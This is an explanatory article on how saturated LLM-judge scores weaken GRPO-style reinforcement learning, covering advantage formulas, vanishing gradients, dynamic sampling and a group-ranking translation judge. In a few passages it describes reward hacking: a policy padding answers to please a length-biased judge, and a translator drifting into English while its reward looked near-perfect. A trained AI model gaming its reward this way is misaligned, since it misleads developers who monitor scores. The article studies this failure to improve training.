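# Score Saturation in LLM-Judge Rewards for Reinforcement Learning

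## From a judge's rating to a training update

Score saturation occurs when most answers receive the highest mark on the scale. It has become a practical problem in training language models because developers often use one model to grade another's answers and then use the grades to guide training. Some common training methods use only the differences between grades for the same prompt, so when every answer to a prompt gets full marks, the grades contribute nothing to training.

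### Why training uses a judge

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a number called its reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely.

For some tasks, an ordinary program can compute the reward by comparing a maths answer with the known result or running the tests that come with a programming exercise. Much of what people ask of a language model has no single correct answer to check against. A doctor could explain a diagnosis well in many ways, and a program that matched words against one reference answer would fail most of them. An older approach is to collect human preferences between answers and train a separate scoring model on them. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this takes a lot of preference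 data, and that developers lose detailed control over the criteria because the preferences express them only in aggregate.

The newer remedy is to use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the prompt, the policy's answer and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Developers can change the grading standard by editing the instructions.

The simplest verdict is a pointwise rating. The judge sees each answer on its own and gives it a single overall score, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, which is used as the reward.

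The other common arrangement is a rubric, a list of criteria that usually belongs to one particular prompt. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into four categories: "Essential" for facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid, "Important" for key reasoning, "Optional" for style or extra depth, and "Pitfall" for common mistakes. The judge checks the answer against each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is a plain sum or average, which becomes a weighted sum when the criteria differ in importance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, write it as

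$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Undesirable behaviour has a negative weight. The denominator is the number of points that a perfect answer would collect, so a perfect answer earns 1.

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely condition, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care and 2 for using plain language, and subtracts 2 for recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. An answer that names the condition and explains when to seek urgent care, but uses jargon, scores 8 out of 10, for a reward of 0.8. If it also recommends the drug, the reward drops to 0.6. An answer that earns no points and loses none gets 0.

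The formula varies between papers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits an answer for each undesirable behaviour it avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under this formula, the answer in jargon scores 10/12, or 0.83, and the answer that meets no criterion scores 2/12 because it doesn't recommend the drug. When no weight is negative, as in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both formulas give the same number.

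Some methods combine features of an overall rating and a rubric. Zhang and colleagues also let the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. Wolfe describes a version in which the judge receives the whole rubric, including the weights, and returns one overall score.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the reward, then compares each answer's reward with that prediction. The second network is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO removes this network and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

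A step begins with a prompt, for which the policy writes a rollout group of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; 4 to 16 is more usual with a judge, and Zhang and colleagues sampled eight. The judge rates each answer. The next operation turns the ratings into advantages, the numbers that fix how strongly each answer is to become more or less likely:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \varepsilon}$$

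Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far they spread around the mean. The constant $\varepsilon$ is there only to prevent division by zero. *DeepSeekMath* gives the formula without it, but software needs a safeguard like it, and ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* sets it to 0.000001 by default.

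A group of four answers rated 9, 7, 6 and 4 has a mean of 6.5. In the form given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances here are 6.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 6.25, which average 3.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.80. The constant is too small to matter here.

| Rating | Rating minus group mean | Advantage |
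|---|---|---|
| 9 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| 7 | +0.5 | +0.28 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −1.39 |

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in the answers rated 9 and 7, pushing about five times as hard for the 9, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other two. A clipping rule limits the change in one step. Once a token's probability has moved a certain distance from its old value in the intended direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. The original method also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. This penalty is separate from the advantage, and it is off by default in Hugging Face's widely available implementation, according to its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*.

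The answer rated 6 loses probability even though 6 may be a decent rating. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a GRPO advantage measures an answer only against the other answers to the same prompt. A harsher judge that rated the same answers 6, 4, 3 and 1 would produce the same advantages.

### The variant without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives why subtracting the mean is justified. The average update stays the same if a quantity that does not depend on the answer is subtracted from every reward, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one and an equal push on all of them cancels out. The subtraction reduces the noise from one sample to the next. The group mean does include the answer's own reward, but that only shrinks the result by a fixed factor. In the example,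 the other three answers average 5.67, so the answer with a 9 beats them by 3.33, and its 2.5 in the table is three quarters of that.

The division has no such excuse. The standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts in training, and prompts whose rewards hardly differ count for more than they otherwise would. Liu and colleagues therefore drop it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses

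$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

and the advantages in the example are simply the middle column of the table: +2.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by answer length from the original objective, because that division softens the penalty on long wrong answers. Hugging Face's implementation has a setting that turns the scaling by standard deviation off.

### Four tens

If the judge rated every answer six points higher, the ratings on a scale without a ceiling would be 15, 13, 12 and 10, and the advantages would not change. On a scale that stops at 10, all four answers would get a 10. The mean would be 10, and each answer's distance from the mean would be 0, as would the standard deviation. Each answer's advantage would then be 0 divided by the small constant, which is 0.

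Without the constant, the formula would be 0 divided by 0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is undefined and follows standard implementations in setting the advantages to zero, so the group contributes no gradient from the reward. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, also gives zero advantages because 10 minus 10 is 0. The result would be the same if all four scores were 1. The drift penalty, if it is on, can still change the policy, but it carries no information about which answer was better. The developer has paid for four answers and four judgments, but only the other prompts in the batch can contribute a gradient from their rewards.

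### Coarse scales, saturation, ties and equal quality

Coarseness is one of several easily confused problems that can stop ratings from being useful. A coarse scale has few possible values, which the grading instructions set before the policy writes anything. Eight answers on a five-point scale must include at least one tie, but four answers can all get different scores, such as 5, 4, 3 and 2.

Ratings saturate when they cluster at the top of the scale. Even a fine-grained scale, such as 1 to 100, saturates if the judge gives nearly every answer 100. A tie occurs whenever two answers in a group have the same reward, which can happen anywhere on a coarse or fine scale. Wolfe mentions judges that give mostly 3s on a scale from 1 to 5, which produces many ties but no saturation.

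Answers with equal ratings may not be equally good. If four answers rated 10 do have the same merit, zero advantages are correct, because there is nothing to prefer. But under the medical rubric, the answer in jargon earned 0.8. An answer that meets all three positive criteria in plain language but recommends the drug to which the patient is allergic gets 10 points minus 2, so it also earns 0.8. Few doctors would call these two equally good. The judge made no mistake and neither answer reached the top of the scale; the weights happened to add up to the same total. Telling the two kinds of tie apart requires information beyond the ratings, such as a person's ranking of the answers. A judge can also give a 9 and a 7 to answers of equal merit, and GRPO will then favor the higher-rated one for no reason.

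The saturation rate is the share of answers that receive the highest possible score. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have the same reward, averaged over groups. A uniform group is a rollout group in which all answers have the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Zhang and colleagues track the tie rate and the share of uniform groups when comparing yes/no and ten-point verdicts. Hugging Face's software logs the fraction of samples whose group has no spread in reward.

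Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tie rate with a group of eight answers, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Eight answers form 28 pairs. The only ties are the 15 pairs among the six answers at 0.8, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. GRPO still gets a training signal from this group because the rewards are not all equal. The mean is 0.675, and the advantages are +0.47 for each answer at 0.8, −0.28 for the answer at 0.6 and −2.56 for the answer at 0. The policy learns to avoid the failed answer but does not learn which of the six top answers is best. The saturation rate is zero because no answer receives the maximum reward of 1.

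| Rewards in the group | Highest possible | Saturation rate | Tie rate | Uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 4 | 10 | 0% | 0% | no |
| 10, 10, 10, 4 | 10 | 75% | 50% | no |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 10 | 0% | 100% | yes |
| 0.8 (six times), 0.6, 0 | 1 | 0% | 53.6% | no |

Reward exploitation, called reward hacking in much of the literature, means raising the judge's score without raising the quality that the score stands for. This can happen because the reward is only a proxy for quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the sum of rubric verdicts as such a proxy. If the judge favours long answers, for example, a policy can increase its reward by padding its answers.

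## What equal and nearly equal scores do to learning

### How often a whole group gets the top score

A group whose answers all get the top score adds nothing to training. Suppose the judge gives the top score to any one answer to a certain prompt with probability $p$. The policy samples its $G$ answers independently, so the whole group gets the top score with probability

$$P(\text{all top}) = p^G$$

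| Chance of the top score, $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 0.64 | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 41.0% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.98 | 92.2% | 85.1% | 72.4% |

At a saturation rate of 64%, a developer who samples eight answers per prompt loses 2.8% of the groups if every prompt has the same $p$. The loss can be much larger if $p$ varies. If $p$ is 0.98 for half the prompts and 0.30 for the other half, the average is still 0.64, but 85.1% of the groups in the first half are all-top and almost none in the second. The overall loss is then 42.5%, fifteen times the estimate from the average alone.

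The average understates the loss because $p^G$ rises more steeply as $p$ approaches 1, so easy prompts add many more all-top groups than hard prompts remove. For a given average, the loss is smallest when every prompt has the same $p$ and largest when the judge gives the top score to every answer on some prompts and to none on the rest. In the latter case, the share of all-top groups equals the saturation rate. A saturation rate of 64% can therefore mean a loss of anywhere from 2.8% to 64% of groups of eight, and the developer has to count the all-top groups to find the actual loss.

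Real prompts do differ this much. In *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), Xiong, Ye and colleagues found that a small model answering maths problems marked right or wrong got four answers out of four right on 35.3% of the prompts, and 256 out of 256 right on 10.2%. If all the prompts had been equally hard, the first figure would mean a success rate of 77% on each, and 256 correct answers in a row would almost never happen. Xiong and colleagues stress the fall from 35.3% to 10.2%, which they take as evidence that many uniform groups are an accident of small samples and that more answers per prompt would recover the signal. With a judge, this works only if some answers get a lower score. No group size helps if the judge gives a 10 to every competent answer, because $p$ is then 1.

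### Little variation, little gradient

Exact ties are the end point of a more gradual loss. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt, meaning the update averaged over all the answers the policy might write, shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of the reward shrinks. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

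$$\lVert \nabla V \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected reward on the prompt, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers, $L$ is the answer length in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If $\sigma$ falls to a thousandth of its value, the ceiling on the gradient falls to a hundredth. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds however far the policy is from the best reward it could get.

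When the policy's likely answers to a prompt all earn about the same reward, none of them stands out from the average, and the policy learns little from the prompt even if a much better answer exists. The gradient weights each answer by how likely the policy is to write it, so an excellent answer that the policy would write once in a million attempts adds almost nothing. Common optimisers such as Adam don't fix this, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch and that prompt's share of it stays negligible. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the policy finding the excellent answer, because the developer supplies it.

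Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, by training the small models GPT-2 and T5-base with PPO. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low and almost constant rewards before this training. One was NarrativeQA, which asks for answers to questions about a passage. The model often continued the passage instead of answering, and nearly everything it wrote scored equally badly. Reinforcement learning then tended to change the mean reward more on prompts whose rewards had varied more at the start, with a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

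To rule out bad luck in sampling from a language model's many possible outputs as an explanation, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with a handful of labels, where they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its guesses over several labels per example. Then they gave one label a reward of 1 and every other label a reward of −1. When the label with reward 1 was not among those the model had learned to guess, reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. The same happened when the starting reward was fairly high.

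The usual adjustments did not help. On NarrativeQA, the mean training reward was 0.10 with default settings and 0.08 or less with higher learning rates, higher temperatures or a bonus for varied output. A round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. A much smaller round, with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples, led to 96% of the reward achieved with the full round.

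Most of the flat prompts in these experiments had rewards at the bottom of the scale, whereas saturation puts rewards at the top. The theorem covers both cases. When a judge gives nearly every answer a 10, the policy is already close to the highest score it can earn, so a vanishing gradient is correct for the objective as written. The harm is that training has no incentive to improve answers beyond what the judge's top score can reflect, because the objective doesn't include that further quality.

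### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the older kind of reward model, which learns from preferences. Developers usually grade such models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so an accurate model can still give nearly equal scores. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores over the initial policy's answers, averaged over prompts. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score.

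A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy slowly if it ranks all the likely answers correctly but gives them almost identical scores. Another model might rank nearly every pair of answers incorrectly but score one good answer far above the rest, and the policy would learn that answer quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that such a pair of reward models exists for any starting policy, but their proof covers only simplified policies with a separate parameter for every possible answer.

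The experiments needed a true reward that could be computed, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM. The policy was Pythia-2.8B. Five reward models were trained on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, each with a different share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. A sixth kept the order of the true reward's scores but shrank the differences between them. All scores were put on a common scale before they were compared.

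| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Trained, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Trained, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on models that ordered about a third of the pairs wrongly. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward even more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. I would not rely on the second correlation, especially its sign, because the comparison included a model built to be accurate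 but give nearly equal scores. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

High variance is not useful in itself, however. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and could fall, which Razin and colleagues attribute to reward exploitation. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

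A saturated judge that scores in whole numbers loses more information than the squeezed reward model, whose decimal scores still ranked the answers correctly. When the judge gives two unequal answers a 10, their order is lost, and the tie counts against the judge's accuracy. The effect on learning also depends on the training method. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others and does not divide by the spread. GRPO's per-group scaling would enlarge the squeezed differences again, but it would enlarge other differences too.

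### Seven tens and a nine

If the judge gives seven answers a 10 and the eighth a 9, the mean is 9.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. If the eighth answer gets a 1 instead, the mean is 8.875 and the standard deviation is 2.98.

| Ratings | Each 10, with scaling | Odd one out, with scaling | Each 10, without | Odd one out, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven 10s, one 9 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
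| seven 10s, one 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +1.125 | −7.875 |

With per-group scaling, the policy gets the same update for a slight blemish as for a disaster. Without it, the second update is nine times as strong as the first. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ in place of $n$ gives +0.35 and −2.47, again in both cases.) As *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out, in a group with only two reward values the scaled advantages depend solely on how many answers have each value. If a fraction $f$ of the group has the lower one, the advantages are

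$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

and the size of the gap has dropped out. With two answers per group, scaling keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. A 10 against a 9 then looks exactly like a 10 against a 1.

Saturated prompts often produce this pattern. When $p$ is 0.98, 85.1% of groups of eight are all-top, 13.9% have exactly one lower rating, and 1% have more. All-top groups provide no learning signal, so in 93% of the groups that do provide one, it depends on a single lower rating.

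Suppose this rating was a mistake and the answer deserved a 10 like the rest. Every token in a good answer then gets an advantage of −2.65. Random errors of this kind cancel out over many groups and only make the gradient noisier, but errors that follow a pattern add up. For example, a judge that sometimes takes off a point when an answer lacks a closing summary would teach the policy to write closing summaries. Scaling would make this push as strong as if the judge had taken off nine points.

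*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models the reward as a true value plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. When the true values in a group are close together and the noise is comparatively large, dividing by the group's standard deviation mostly amplifies noise. In the paper's experiments with a trained reward model on open-ended prompts, removing this division improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers. Removing it made little difference where the reward was sparse and noise-free.

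*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the spread of rewards in each group gives both similar advantages. The paper also tested training without this division, which improved faster and reached a higher reward. This is limited evidence against the division, because the comparison used the training reward itself as its measure, and the version without the division multiplied its advantages by a fixed factor of 6, which also changes the size of the training steps.

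*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to recommend items, reports the most dramatic failure. One of its rewards was the fraction of people who had named an item. With scaling, an item with one vote out of 40 could earn the same advantage as an item with all 40, though the paper calls this fortyfold amplification a worst case. One run drifted far from its starting model after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence (a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ) rose from 0.6 to 47. But another model, with a control on output length, trained normally with the same kind of reward.

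Scaling can also help when the 9 marks a real flaw, because it keeps a nearly saturated prompt useful where the unscaled update would be weak. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* accepts this argument for reliable rewards. Whether to scale therefore depends on whether the judge's one-point differences are real, which a high saturation rate does not show. Amplified noise is also one reason for replacing ratings with comparisons when training agents on open-ended tasks.

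### What drives the update when the judge's score is constant

When all the answers in a group get the same score, GRPO's KL-divergence penalty still pushes the model back towards its behaviour before training. This is the only remaining push on that prompt, however much better the new answers are. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for maths from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Some training setups subtract the penalty from each answer's reward, so the rewards in a tied group differ slightly, and per-group scaling turns these differences into full-sized advantages.

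The same goes for any other term in the reward. *DAPO* deducts points for excessive length, starting at 16,384 tokens and rising linearly to a full point at 20,480. If this penalty is added to a judge's score between 0 and 1, and the judge gives all eight answers a 1, an answer of 17,408 tokens ends up with 0.75 while the seven shorter ones keep their 1. The advantages are then +0.38 for each shorter answer and −2.65 for the long one. The length penalty would have had little effect if the judge's scores had varied, but here it determines the whole update.

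Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, proved a lemma about a case of this kind. In their system, TraceLift, the policy writes only the reasoning for a problem. A second, fixed model called the executor turns the reasoning into a program or an answer, which software then checks. The reward is

$$r = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,s\,u$$

where $x$ is 1 if the result passes the check and 0 otherwise, $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning, and $u$ is the increase in the executor's success rate compared with having no reasoning to read. Write $q$ for the success rate with the reasoning and $q_0$ for the rate without it, so that $u = q - q_0$. If a judge supplies $s$ and gives every piece of reasoning in the group the same score $c$, the expected reward becomes

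$$0.5(1+c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

The second term is the same for every answer in the group, so subtracting the mean removes it. The first term is $q$ times a positive constant. The judge can change the size of the unscaled advantages, but the ranking of the answers by expected reward depends only on the executor's success. For example, two pieces of reasoning, one clean and one muddled, might both raise the success rate from 0.4 to 0.8. If the judge gives the clean one a quality score of 0.9 and the muddled one 0.5, their expected rewards are 0.58 and 0.50. If the judge gives both a 1, each has an expected reward of 0.60.

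Han and colleagues normally use a scoring model trained on sound and deliberately flawed reasoning for the same problem. When they replaced it with a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same rubric, 573 of 600 logged samples got the maximum score, a saturation rate of 95.5%. At that rate, at least 69% of groups of eight would have a constant judge score. The resulting policy led to correct programs on 51.5% of coding tasks, against 54.9% with the trained scorer and 52.3% with no quality score. From the lemma, one would expect about the same result as with no quality score, and the two results differ by nine tasks out of 1,228.

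### Skipping the uniform groups

*DAPO* also introduced dynamic sampling, the best-known way of dealing with uniform groups. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The software discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, then draws more prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Without this step, fewer prompts contribute to each update as the policy improves. In a batch of 512 prompts with 42.5% uniform groups, about 294 would be left, and the gradient would be smaller and noisier. The score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 42 to 50 when *DAPO* added dynamic sampling as its last component.

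The method avoids computing updates that would have had no effect, but the policy must first write the answers that the software discards. With a judge, the developer also pays to have those answers rated. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises this waste and proposes predicting which prompts will give mixed results before generating any answers. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) also chooses its prompts in advance, and used 29.6% fewer answers than dynamic sampling in a maths run. *DAPO* argues that the slowest answers usually determine the generation time, so generating some extra answers need not delay training much.

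Persisting with one prompt until its answers differ would be costlier still. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

answers when there are two possible rewards. That is 3 answers at $p = 0.5$ and 50 at $p = 0.98$.

This kind of filtering also does not always improve results. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6 on the test problems with it and 71.2 without it.

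A more basic objection to dynamic sampling with a judge is that eight answers rated 10 may still differ in quality, and discarding them does not reveal how. When a program has checked eight maths answers and found them all correct, skipping the prompt does little harm, because the policy can already get the answer right, which is all the reward measures. Dynamic sampling replaces the discarded prompts with others on which the judge's scores vary. In the earlier example, where half the prompts had $p = 0.98$ and half had 0.30, removing the all-top groups would cut the first half's share of the batch from 50% to 13%. Most of the groups that remained from that half would have seven 10s and one lower rating.

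Adding artificial samples with a reward of 0 to a group of correct answers does not teach the policy which correct answer is best, because the correct answers all still get the same advantage. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that adding one such sample to eight answers with a reward of 1 gives each of the eight an advantage of +0.33, and adding eight gives each +0.97. The paper reports that larger advantages did not lead to better performance.

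## Translations rated out of ten, and why ratings pile up at the top

A Chinese sentence offering a "seven-five discount" on every dish means that customers pay 75% of the price. "All menu items are 25% off today" is therefore a correct translation, while "All menu items are 75% off today" triples the discount. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rate the two translations separately, and each got 10 out of 10. When the model rated them together, it gave the correct one a 10 and the other a 1. If these two translations were a whole rollout group, the separate ratings would give both an advantage of zero. The joint ratings would give the correct one +4.5 and the other −4.5, before any per-group scaling.

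The paper has three more examples, with Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. Three versions of a headline about Afghan women's political "status", "role" or "clout" each got 10 when rated separately, but 10, 9 and 8 when rated together. Two versions of a sentence about an American court also got 10 each when rated separately, but the one that left "Circuit" out of the court's name got 6 when they were rated together. In the last example, a translation with invented content got 5 and a stiff but accurate one got 4 when rated separately, but they got 2 and 8 when rated together. Rating translations separately can therefore tie them at 10 or, lower on the scale, put them in the wrong order.

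### How often a translation gets a 10

Yang and colleagues measured saturation rates on seven test sets. Six contain ordinary translations between English and Chinese, German or Russian. The seventh, Seed-X-Challenge, consists of Chinese and English sentences full of idioms, slang and specialist terms. The table gives each judge's lowest and highest rates across the seven sets.

| Judge | Saturation rate, rated separately | Saturation rate, rated jointly |
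|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.2–64.0% | 22.0–39.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.6–47.4% | 3.4–13.1% |

Some of these 10s were surely deserved. Yang and colleagues noticed that human ratings of randomly chosen translations also cluster near the top of the scale, so for the test sets with human ratings, they included in each group the translations that people had rated lowest and highest. Without a figure for how many translations deserved a 10, the saturation rates do not show how many 10s were mistakes.

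The harm done by a given saturation rate also depends on whether translations are rated jointly or separately. Most of the test groups had two, three or four translations, in the ratio 1:1:3, for an average of 3.4. A judge that gave exactly one 10 in every group would have a saturation rate of 29% and no uniform groups. Gemini's joint ratings could be close to this pattern. With separate ratings, every translation of an easy sentence could get a 10.

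Ranking accuracy is better evidence of error because it compares the ratings with a known order. It measures how often the judge correctly rates one translation as better than, worse than or equal to another in the same group. The averages below cover the six sets whose reference order did not come from Gemini.

| Scorer | Average accuracy | Seed-X-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 40.0% | 44.7% |
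| Gemini-2.5-Pro, separately | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, jointly | 70.1% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, separately | 51.7% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, jointly | 67.7% | 81.8% |

The challenge set pairs an expert's translation with the best of four attempts by a weak model, and Yang and colleagues assume that the expert's is always better. When DeepSeek-R1 rated the translations in these pairs separately, it did hardly better than random scores. A tie counts as an error when one translation is better, so this result doesn't mean that DeepSeek-R1 preferred the weak model's version more than half the time. The low accuracy is partly a result of saturation. In GRPO, a tie gives no signal about which of the two translations is better, whereas a reversed order pushes the policy towards the worse one.

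### Training a judge to compare

Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 are too slow and expensive to judge every group in a training run. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rate groups jointly. They called it the Group Relative Reward Model, which gives the paper its title.

The dataset started with about 18,800 Chinese–English examples. For each source sentence, a translation model wrote two to four candidates, and half the time the group also included a human translation. Gemini-2.5-Pro compared and scored the candidates. The small model first learned to imitate these comparisons. For each group, it writes an analysis, a ranking, and then a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for each translation.

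In a second stage, reinforcement learning improved the judge itself. Its reward was

$$R = C\,(R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{score}})$$

where $C$ is 1 if the written ranking agrees with the scores and 0 if it contradicts them. $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the share of pairs in the right order. $R_{\text{score}}$ rewards correct gaps between scores. For each pair, the judge earns 1 if its gap matches Gemini's exactly, 0.6 if it is off by one point, 0.2 if it is off by two, and nothing beyond that. $R_{\text{score}}$ is the average over pairs.

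Suppose Gemini gave three translations 10, 8 and 5. A prediction of 9, 8 and 4 has the right order, and its three gaps are off by 1, 0 and 1, so it earns 1 for order and 0.73 for gaps, a total of 1.73. A prediction of 10, 10 and 5 earns 0.67 + 0.47 = 1.13, about a third less, because the false tie at the top gets one pair wrong and puts two gaps off by two points. A prediction of 5, 3 and 0 earns the full 2, because the reward depends only on the order and the gaps, not on the absolute scores.

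For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a pointwise judge from the same base model. Its reward depended on how close it came to the scores that Gemini had given each translation separately. The small judge probably picked up Gemini's tendency to give high scores, because if a large share of the target scores are 10s, a judge that always answers 9 or 10 will rarely be far off. The pointwise judge averaged 48.6% in ranking accuracy, and 38.4% on the challenge set, which is worse than random scoring. The joint judge reached 64.4% and 73.9%.

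These two judges differ in their training labels and reward as well as in whether they score the whole group together. A third scorer, a Bradley–Terry reward model, helps to separate the causes. This older kind of model learns from preferences. It converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other, and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the data. The model here was trained on preferences derived from Gemini's annotations, but it scores each translation alone, as a single decimal number without written reasoning. Its average accuracy was 62.1%, close to the joint judge's. Much of the pointwise judge's weakness must therefore come from its training or format, since the Bradley–Terry model also scores translations one at a time.

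Comparing translations has a clearer advantage on the challenge set. The Bradley–Terry model reached 58.8% there, 15 points below the joint judge. MT-Ranker and COMET-poly, two published scorers that use another candidate as input but generate no reasoning, reached 65.7% and 66.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a scorer another translation helps, and that having it reason about the differences helps further. The scorers were trained on different data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

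### English answers to requests for German

The next experiment used these judges to train translators. The policy, again Qwen2.5-7B, first learned from Chinese–English translations with written reasoning, then went through GRPO on ten languages, with four answers per prompt. The joint judge read all four answers at once and gave each a reward. A separate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored the finished policies by rating translations one at a time. Yang and colleagues defend this method because the model had a human translation to compare with, and because averaging over a test set evens out errors in single ratings.

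| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Joint judge | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

With the pointwise judge, the policy began answering in English when the task required German, Spanish or Russian. The score for the seven languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2. Meanwhile, the reward rose quickly and levelled off near its maximum, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the run was successful.

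Chinese-to-English translation improved by 3.5 points in the same run. A drift towards English did no damage there because English is the right language. The pointwise reward still carried useful information about translation quality when the policy couldn't gain by choosing the wrong language. The harm came from the reward's failure to penalize the wrong language, which a test of Chinese-to-English alone would have missed.

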